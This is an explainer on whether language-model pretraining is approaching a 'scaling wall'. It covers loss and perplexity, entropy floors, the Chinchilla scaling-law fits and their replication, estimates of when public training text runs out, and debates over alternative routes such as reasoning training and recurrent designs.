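# Alternative routes around a scaling wall in language models

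## What a scaling wall would be

A scaling wall is a hypothetical point beyond which training a language model on more text, with more computation, would stop making it more capable. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues, and chat systems such as ChatGPT run on one. For years developers improved these models mainly by enlarging them and feeding them more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when the models are used. Talk of a "wall" had already spread in late 2024, when journalists reported that several leading developers had run into trouble with their next models, but people mean quite different things by the word.

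### Tokens, layers and training

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For simplicity, each word here counts as one token. Given "I really like", the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "chocolate", "you" and "it".

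To calculate the probabilities for the next token, the model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer does two things. An attention step updates the list for "like" with information from the lists for "I" and "really", and further arithmetic then changes each list separately. The output of one layer is the input of the next. After the last layer, the model calculates the probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text.

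A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. A standard model produces one token per pass, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. Every pass uses the same number of layers, whether the next token is an obvious "the" or the result of a hard calculation.

Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token of a real text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After one step on the example sentence, the model gives "chocolate" a slightly higher probability after "I really like". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised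 chips. The total amount of arithmetic is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet at following instructions. Developers then train it further. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer, or reward answers that an automatic check finds correct (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The compute later used to answer users' questions is called inference-time compute.

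Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. OpenAI's 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* likewise treats later training as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining created. If this view is right, a wall in pretraining would be serious, since everything afterwards draws on the base model. But researchers disagree about how far the view holds for reinforcement learning.

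### How developers score prediction

The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Lower is better. A correct token adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. Here is the calculation for the example sentence, with invented probabilities for two models. It starts at "really" because nothing comes before "I".

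| Text so far | Correct next token | Weaker model: probability | Weaker model: minus log | Stronger model: probability | Stronger model: minus log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| **Average (loss)** | | | **2.00** | | **1.47** |

The loss is also called log-perplexity. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 7.4 for the weaker model and 4.4 for the stronger. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

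In an explainer on the measure, Raschka points out that a model can lower its loss on its training text by memorising it, so comparisons need test text that is new to the model. Two models also have to split the text into the same tokens, because otherwise their losses are averaged over different units. A low loss on news articles does not guarantee a low loss on computer code.

### A floor in the loss

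One meaning of "wall" is a level of loss that no model can get below. Suppose that people who write "I really like" continue with "chocolate", "tea", "music" or "dogs", each a quarter of the time. The best possible predictor gives each word a probability of 0.25, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A model that gives "chocolate" 0.7 and each of the others 0.1 has a low loss when the word is "chocolate" but a high loss the rest of the time, and its average loss is about 1.82. More training can't bring the average below 1.39, because the remaining uncertainty lies in what people choose to write.

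*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) expresses this as a sum. The expected loss equals the entropy of the text, which is its own unpredictability (1.39 in the example), plus an excess due to the model's shortfall (0.43 for the bolder model). Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute, usually include the entropy floor as a constant. The floor exists because the task is prediction. A large enough network that only had to reproduce its own input could in principle do so perfectly, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes, but even a perfect language model can't always predict the next token with certainty.

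The floor depends on how much text the model is given. If "What is your favourite sweet?" had come before the example, "dogs" would be a very unlikely continuation. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states formally that the uncertainty about the next token, given the tokens before it, is a property of the data rather than the model, and that more preceding text never increases it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a "resolvable" part, which extra context can reduce, and a "subjective" part, which it cannot. More parameters or training data change neither. If a task requires a loss below the subjective part, the paper recommends redefining the task to leave that portion to people.

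Nobody knows where the floor lies for ordinary text or code, which OpenAI lists among the problems of using loss as a metric. The loss alone is not enough to work out the floor. A loss of 1.82 could be a floor of 1.39 plus an excess of 0.43, or a floor of 1.80 plus an excess of 0.02. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* concludes that separating the two would require asking humans how they would continue the text. A flattening loss curve alone therefore does not show that a model is close to the floor.

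A model near the floor would not necessarily be near the level of an average writer. To reach the floor, it would have to predict everything predictable in the text, including the last line of a long calculation. OpenAI expects small improvements in loss near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in ability, but this is a conjecture.

### A shortage of inputs

Pretraining could also stop because developers run out of text, money, electricity or chips, even though a larger run would still lower the loss.

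In December 2024, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, argued that scaling "as usual" had ended with GPT-4-class models because these had already used most of the readily available text data. The paper did not conclude that scaling was over, because developers still had untried options, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts, and only failed attempts would show that these options were worthless. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI told TIME that high-quality data was particularly scarce for reasoning and mathematics, but he expected developers to find new methods at each tenfold increase in scale, as they had before.

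A training run may also be technically feasible but not worth its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asked a conference audience whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. He added, as quoted in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." Narayanan and his co-authors thought this commercial question mattered more than the technical one.

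Physical limits are harder to overcome. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange data, and adding more chips does not eliminate the time this takes. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this delay starts to hold back training runs at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Both estimates assume current practice, and processing much more data between parameter updates might change them.

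Whether a method helps depends on which input runs short. One that uses more compute to get more ability out of the same text would help if text were scarce, but it would not relieve a shortage of chips and might make it worse.

### Falling loss without new ability

In a third case, the loss keeps falling and every input is available, but the model stops improving at anything people want it to do. This can happen because the loss averages all tokens equally. If the weaker model in the table gave "like" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its loss would drop from 2.00 to 1.80, but it would be no better at predicting what the writer likes. In real text, the tokens that answer a hard question are a tiny share of the total. Raschka warns that loss does not directly measure factual accuracy or reasoning, and OpenAI, which favours the measure, concedes that it corresponds to no task anyone cares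 about.

One view of how language models work also gives a more specific reason to expect such a split. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that some experts think the models work mainly by sophisticated memorisation and by filling in between examples they have seen. On that view, the models' vast knowledge hides weak reasoning, and at some point more of the same training would no longer be a cost-effective way to improve that reasoning. Other researchers dispute this, citing signs that models form abstract concepts and combine them.

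Ability can also improve without a drop in loss. OpenAI notes that when a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, its ability rises sharply but its loss on the test text stays the same. Loss is therefore a poor measure of what happens after pretraining.

A model's abilities also differ from its economic effect. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. The capability exists, but no one can rely on it. Products and customers may lag years behind what models can do, so disappointing sales would be weak evidence of a wall.

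### Plateau, slowdown and rising cost

A hard plateau is a lasting stop in capability gains despite continued spending. In a slowdown, gains continue but are smaller or less frequent. A third possibility is that each gain takes more money or compute than the last, which can go on for a long time without a slowdown.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a model's excess loss, so that the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40, then 0.32, then 0.26. The third step reduces the loss by about 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the first, and takes a hundred times as much compute. Progress has not hit a wall, and the steps can still arrive on schedule if budgets grow fast enough. For a long time they did. According to figures from Hobbs and colleagues, the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, while its cost rose 2.8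 times a year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold roughly every 20 months. Once budgets stop growing that fast, the rising cost of each step slows progress, even if the relation between compute and loss has not changed.

The OECD paper includes both "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows" among its scenarios for 2030 and considers both plausible. It compares slowing to antibiotic discovery, which flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s and then declined as researchers exhausted the easy finds. It compares stalling to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Faster flight was still possible, but drag made it impractical for passengers, so this stall happened because the cost of more speed rose too steeply to be worth paying. The stalling scenario also allows for causes such as a collapse in investment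 or a change of policy. Progress would stop in those cases too, but not at a hard plateau, because the spending would have stopped first.

Everyday usage of the term is looser. Platformer's article *AI companies hit a scaling wall* described diminishing returns to ever-larger models, which is a slowdown or a rise in cost. Companies may also pause building larger models because they have found a cheaper way to make progress. The newsletter Transformer reported that companies had moved compute into training models to reason partly because, for a time, this gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Outsiders would see no larger model appear whether a developer had hit a wall or found a cheaper method, but in the second case the developer can go back to pretraining when the cheap gains run out.

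### The other routes

Pretraining could stop improving language models because loss reached a floor, inputs ran short, or lower loss no longer brought greater ability. Developers might still be able to turn compute, data and research into more capable models in other ways. One argument holds that a hard plateau is unlikely because several such routes exist and all of them would have to fail. The strength of this argument depends on how much each route could improve models by itself, and on whether whatever stopped pretraining would stop the other routes too.

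A model that reasons in text writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it spends many more forward passes on a hard question than on an easy one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves that reasoning by training the model on its own attempts and rewarding those that an automatic check finds correct. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, which adds steps of computation per token without adding parameters. A diffusion language model starts from a masked or corrupted sequence and refines many positions at once, over several rounds, until the text is finished, rather than writing from left to right.

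## The argument that several routes make a plateau less likely

The argument that a hard plateau is unlikely, because every route would have to fail, has four premises:

1. The routes have different bottlenecks. Whatever stops one of them, such as a shortage of new text, does not automatically stop the others.
2. Each route can carry real gains. It can keep raising ability for years, and on more than a few kinds of task.
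3. A replacement can be ready when the old route fades. Someone has already invented it, or soon will, and it works at the size of today's largest models.
4. The failures of the routes are not strongly linked. The failure of one does not make the failure of the rest much more likely.

Premises 1 and 4 are separate claims, because routes with different technical bottlenecks can still fail together. Longer reasoning and extra loops run into different limits, but both use more compute, so a collapse in investment would halt both. This matters because the routes' chances of failure can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent, and a shared cause can stop every route at once.

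People who make the argument tend to rely on only some of these premises.

### Chain of thought, with recurrence in reserve

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human programmers and then human AI researchers in 2027. Taylor Lunt, who uses language models for programming, thought this far too fast. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) predicted that language models would plateau because they are good at "shallow" thinking but not "deep" thinking. Shallow thinking covers recall and step-by-step logic, including arithmetic of any length, while deep thinking finds new and useful connections, as in a clever joke or a scientific idea. Lunt admitted that this was an intuition from working with the models and offered no proof.

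Part of the case concerned the transformer itself. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing a token. It may manage "23 + 15 =", but it can't work out in one pass that the number 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1 under the Collatz rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add 1). A chain of thought gets around the limit by writing the steps down, but Lunt called it a "hack". The model is like a person who has to write one word every ten seconds and then loses all memory of the problem except the words on the page.

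Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *My AI Predictions for 2027* that chain of thought was probably sufficient, given enough training in using it. If it wasn't, recurrent designs might become competitive within a few years, and several groups were already working on them. These designs carry forward a model's internal vectors instead of only its words, which forecasters call "neuralese". If Lunt had found the real bottleneck, companies would soon notice and put much more money into recurrent models. Kokotajlo expected all this within a decade.

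He also changed Lunt's thought experiment by giving the forgetful person an implant that writes thoughts into a text file and displays the file on the retina. This would be miserable at first, but after years of practice the person would think far better than on the first day, though still less efficiently than other people. Kokotajlo conceded that the lack of recurrence probably holds models back considerably. He compared the first superhuman AI programmer to the first viable aeroplanes, which were terrible by today's standards.

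This reply does not need the full argument. If chain of thought is enough (premise 2), the other routes hardly matter. If it isn't, recurrence has to be ready in time (premise 3) and has to avoid the problem that made chain of thought insufficient (premise 4). It would avoid the problem if written words held too little information, but not if nobody could check the answers well enough to reward the right ones.

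There is little evidence that recurrent designs will be ready if scaling stalls. In 2023 and 2024 Kokotajlo asked friends at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how far such designs were from use in flagship models, and they generally said "a few years away". He said the sample was neither large nor scientific. Another commenter suggested diffusion models as a further alternative, since Google had already previewed one.

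Other readers corrected Lunt's account of the lost memory. When a model processes a new token, its attention steps read the vectors that earlier tokens produced in the layers below, so much of the earlier work remains available. The model loses only what a layer computed internally but left out of its output, and it can recompute that. Lunt then narrowed the complaint to repeated computation, which means deep thinking takes a lot of compute but is still possible.

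### The cost of search

In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, Lunt gave a reason why none of these fixes would be enough. Chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Leaving out obvious blunders reduces the number to about 10⁴⁰, and every further pattern a player learns rules out more. On this account, deep thinking discovers the patterns that shallow thinking applies.

Lunt's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself over three days. Lunt estimates that playing one game with the finished program takes 10 to 100 billion times less compute than training it did. A language model answering a question, like the finished program, applies patterns it already has. To solve a problem that needs new patterns, it would have to do something like AlphaGo Zero's training while answering.

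Lunt's "very rough guess" was that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, would have needed at least a million times more compute for this. If the available compute grew 2.25 times a year, closing a millionfold gap would take about 17 years, and researchers would still need to invent the algorithms. Problems in medicine or economics would take longer, because no one can simulate a human body or an economy as quickly as a game of Go.

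This directly challenges premises 2 and 4. If hard problems require this much search, then chain of thought, looping and diffusion all run short of compute for the same reason. Lunt calls recurrence and neuralese "just optimizations to a flawed process".

The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the case. It rests on a comparison between solving a new problem and learning Go from nothing, but a researcher starts from everything the field already knows. Lunt makes the same point about human geniuses, who get further partly because they have absorbed more of the existing insights. Language models have also begun to learn somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, saw little fundamental difference between self-play in games and the training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that attempted hard problems and learned from its correct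 answers. But R1 learned this way before its release, and Lunt thinks a model must be able to do so while working on a new problem. The dispute is therefore largely about how well patterns from training carry over to problems unlike those in the training.

A reader suggested inventing three simple board games, having language models and people play them in a tournament, and repeating it each year with new human players. If newer models were as bad as older ones, the reader would expect slower progress. Lunt later ran a similar experiment and reported the results in the comments on *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*. They partly support both sides. Better models played better, but their advantage was smaller on complex games, where Lunt expected deep thinking to matter most.

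### Proposals already on the shelf

Alexander made a more general version of the argument in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was responding to people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human, is far off because it needs a "new paradigm". Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs one, but disputes that this makes it far off.

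He reasons that companies won't risk much on a new method while the current one still gets better results from more compute. If it stopped doing so, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals they already had. One of these would work, and scaling would continue from where it had left off. The argument doesn't require knowing in advance which proposal will work. It relies mainly on a replacement being ready (premise 3), and on at least one proposal being good enough to produce large gains (premise 2).

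By Alexander's account, companies don't try these proposals at full size while scaling works, so nobody can be sure that they would work at that size. Some may also be slow to adopt. Lunt notes that recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run because their steps must happen one after another, and suspects that they may need hardware that doesn't separate memory from computation. Companies could not build new chips in a few months.

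Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, and the large computers now exist. A new method could therefore be scaled up faster if it runs well on those computers.

There is at least one precedent. Carlini recalls people saying in late 2024 that models would not get better than GPT-4, and then reinforcement learning produced OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. But he worries that this was a one-off, or that each further trick will be harder to find than the last. Another trick is also not guaranteed to improve models at the old rate, though Alexander expects it to. If it improved them more slowly, it would prevent a hard plateau but not a slowdown.

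### How long a new method might take

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, also called the Lindy effect, to estimate how long a new invention would take if none of the existing routes works. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* quotes Wikipedia's definition: the future life expectancy of a non-perishable thing, such as a technology or an idea, is proportional to its current age. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

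Alexander's figures fit a formula. If a method has lasted *a* years, the probability of a successor within the next *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*). For the transformer, which has lasted nine years, the probability is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. The table applies the formula to the dated milestones on his list.

| Milestone | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
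|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The result depends heavily on the choice of milestone. Alexander uses the transformer and deep learning because well-known sceptics usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. The rule gives a 25% chance only after 20 years if the mistake goes back to the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, but after eight months if the next step need only match chain of thought. The rule can't settle how large a change AI needs, which is what people disagree about.

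The list also contains only ideas that led to today's language models, chosen with hindsight. Carlini mentions others that didn't, including expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules and failed, and support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning that hit a hard limit. His example from outside computing is the American space programme, which landed people on the Moon eleven years after NASA's founding and has not landed anyone there since 1972. Alexander's 25% is also the chance of any advance as large as the transformer, so the chance of one that removes the particular obstacle is lower.

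The rule does reasonably well when applied to the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have put the median date of the next comparable advance at 1985. On Alexander's list, that advance came in 2010. The rule would have given a 21% chance of waiting 34 years or longer, so the long gap doesn't refute it, but a forecast this wide is hard to refute.

The rule also uses only the transformer's age, and people know more than that about AI research. One commenter on Lunt's post called the Lindy effect very weak evidence that anyone can ignore after looking at the facts directly. But Alexander also expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI systems themselves, to speed up discovery, so he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait. He answers the objection that the easy ideas are gone by saying that fields usually gain researchers as they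 age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant.

If discoveries do come at a constant rate, though, the age of the last one is irrelevant. Kokotajlo's guess assumes such a rate. As a commenter quotes him, he gives "maybe like 8%/yr" to a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. That gives 22% within three years and 50% within a little over eight, very close to Alexander's figures for the transformer. But the two are estimating different events, and they wrote *AI 2027* together, so the match is weak confirmation. If no such advance had appeared by 2035, the Lindy median would have grown to another 18 years, while Kokotajlo's would still be about eight.

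The long end of the estimate matters more than the 25% for the question of a plateau. If scaling stopped and every shelved proposal failed, Alexander's rule would give even odds of a plateau lasting nine years or more, and a one-in-four chance of one lasting over 27. He uses the estimate instead to show that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. His case against a long plateau depends on at least one of the shelved proposals working.

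### What the sceptics say is missing

Critics often complain that language models need far too much experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager in Florida, who can take the driving test after 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles. The article quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. He wants systems that learn by acting and that use sights and sounds as well as words to build a "world model", an internal picture of how actions lead to consequences. A robot using a Meta model of this type moved specific objects on command without having seen them before.

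If LeCun is right, the routes share a weakness. Looped and diffusion models still learn mostly by predicting words in text. Reinforcement learning lets a model act and see the result, but mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer. The reply in Transformer is that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that language models may reach AGI before any alternative does. Kokotajlo's reply would also apply, since he expects the first superhuman programmer to be inefficient in various ways, including its use of data.

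Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", and says the field is now back to research, "just with big computers". He is describing where the next gains will come from, and they could still be large, so he is less pessimistic than people sometimes make him sound. But his view casts doubt on premise 3, because researchers may still have to find the replacement that Alexander expects companies to already have.

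Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued with Alexander about this since 2022. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the probability that it does at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. Marcus says the models lack reliable long-term memory and an internal model of a changing world that they can query and reason about. He also thinks they will probably need to manipulate symbols, as older AI programs did.

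Much depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. For Marcus, a larger system that combined a language model with a memory for symbolic statements would qualify. His challenge was about a future GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3. A model trained to reason by reinforcement learning already differs from that, so its success would neither prove him wrong nor show that progress had stopped. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus cites a review from Caltech and Stanford as evidence that reasoning models still fail, but a model can improve and still make mistakes.

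A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is ambiguous in the same way. He said there is probably another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. In March 2026, Marcus treated this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, but Altman was equally predicting that a new route exists. As Marcus points out, Altman did not claim to have found it.

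Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, says current models lack continual learning. A model's parameters stay fixed after release, so it learns nothing lasting from its work, and putting more history into the prompt doesn't change that. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten made a stronger objection, which they credited to the researcher Steven Byrnes. They argued that a system that starts by imitating text can't become a continual learner through later reinforcement learning. Others replied that models already update their parameters during reinforcement learning, and that companies freeze them for practical reasons. A customer whose copy kept learning would need a separate version of the model, and would have to start again with each upgrade.

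Hooker nevertheless supports premise 2 of the argument for several routes. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), she says that "just making the model bigger is done", but she finds reinforcement learning and extra compute at inference time promising, and says they return more per unit of compute than pretraining. When the interviewer raised the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that pretraining still brings gains, she answered that nobody would quadruple the size of their model in the next year. Her answer concerns what companies will pay for and leaves open whether a larger model would be better. She also has a commercial interest, as her company sells an alternative to ever-larger models.

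Hooker was also on the twelve-person panel behind the November 2026 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports the panel's view that good new data is becoming scarce and that the compute behind the largest models has become too expensive. The panel looks to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning for further progress. A shortage of text doesn't rule out any of the three. Expensive compute is a greater problem for longer reasoning, so savings from smaller models and better algorithms would have to cover its cost.

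## Pretraining scaling laws and where they could stop

Scaling laws are the main tool for predicting what a larger pretraining run will achieve. The best-known one models the loss as a fixed minimum plus two terms, one that shrinks with more parameters and one that shrinks with more training text. It can be used to estimate roughly how far pretraining can still lower the loss, and how the loss will be affected if the text runs out first.

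### Two recipes for spending compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law with model size, dataset size and training compute. In a power law, every tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same fraction. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss levelled off. It advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers took a similar approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

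Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

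Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so a loss recorded partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that such a loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, and helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to conclude that model size should grow faster than data.

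### The formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

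The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the parameter penalty to 46% of its previous value, and a tenfold increase in tokens cuts the data penalty to 52%. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes 100 times the compute. The table starts with Chinchilla and shows the results of two such increases in succession.

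| | Chinchilla | Ten times both | A hundred times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.94** | **1.81** | **1.75** |

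Under the formula, the loss never suddenly stops falling. But each hundredfold increase in compute only halves the gap between the loss and its floor, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06.

Equal reductions in loss therefore require larger and larger increases in compute. If we start from Chinchilla and enlarge the model and the data together, the first drop of 0.05 in loss takes about 4.5 times the compute. The second drop multiplies the compute by a further 7, the third by 16, and the fourth by more than 100. Limits on money, chips and power would probably stop this scaling long before the loss reached its floor.

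The smoothness is also an assumption, because any formula of this shape falls smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical fits, not universal theorems. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and tested how well it predicted large ones. The formula described the small runs well, but its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the small and large runs grew. OpenAI's measured losses on its own models from 2022 to 2026 are a more direct check at large scale.

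### How firm the constants are

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered the results of 240 runs from the position and colour of each point in a published chart. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. Rounding the original β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions even worse.

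With the new constants, the predicted loss falls from 1.97 for Chinchilla to 1.89 for a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text. The original constants give 1.81 for the larger model, slightly below the new floor. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, so that difference alone means little. But the larger model's predicted loss is only about 0.07 above the floor under the new constants, compared with 0.12 under the original ones.

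The new fit supports the advice to scale parameters and text together. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) implies that, for a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest when α times the parameter penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 with the original constants, so a smaller model trained on more text should have done better. With the new constants, both are about 0.028. Besiroglu and colleagues likewise find that the optimal ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with theirs, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla.

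The constants also change with the text and the training method. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted the same formula to small standard transformers trained on educational web pages and got a floor of 1.56 and exponents of 0.25 and 0.27. This floor can't be compared with the earlier one because the text and tokens differ. The exponents still affect the compute needed, since at 0.25 making a model ten times larger reduces its parameter penalty to 56% of its previous value, instead of 46% under the earlier fit.

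### When public text could run out

If the supply of text stops growing, the formula's predicted loss does level off. With 14 trillion tokens, the original constants give a data penalty of 0.086 however large the model becomes, so the predicted loss can't go below 1.78. Enlarging the 700-billion-parameter model without limit would lower it by only 0.04.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when developers might run out of text to train on. They started with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web in 2024 at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10–40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. Training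 on that text several times would make it as useful as three to five times as much text, giving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets at the time had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4 times a year. If that growth continued, subject to limits on compute, the median date for using the whole stock of text was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A model trained on all of it at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 20 trillion parameters and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the estimated compute for GPT-4. This is slightly above the level at which Epoch AI expects data movement between chips to start holding back training, so training may reach that limit before it runs out of text.

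Developers would run out of text sooner if they trained small models on more of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers use far more because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a ratio five times higher would use up the available text about a year sooner.

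Both fits imply that a model trained on the entire stock would already have eliminated most of the avoidable loss. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a loss of 1.84, which is 0.02 above the floor, and the original constants give 1.74, which is 0.05 above it. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data behind the fits, however, and ability could still rise considerably if OpenAI's conjecture about small improvements near the floor is right.

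Text from outside the indexed web would postpone a data shortage only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and private messages could delay it by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and several rival companies hold them. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

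### Training on the same text again

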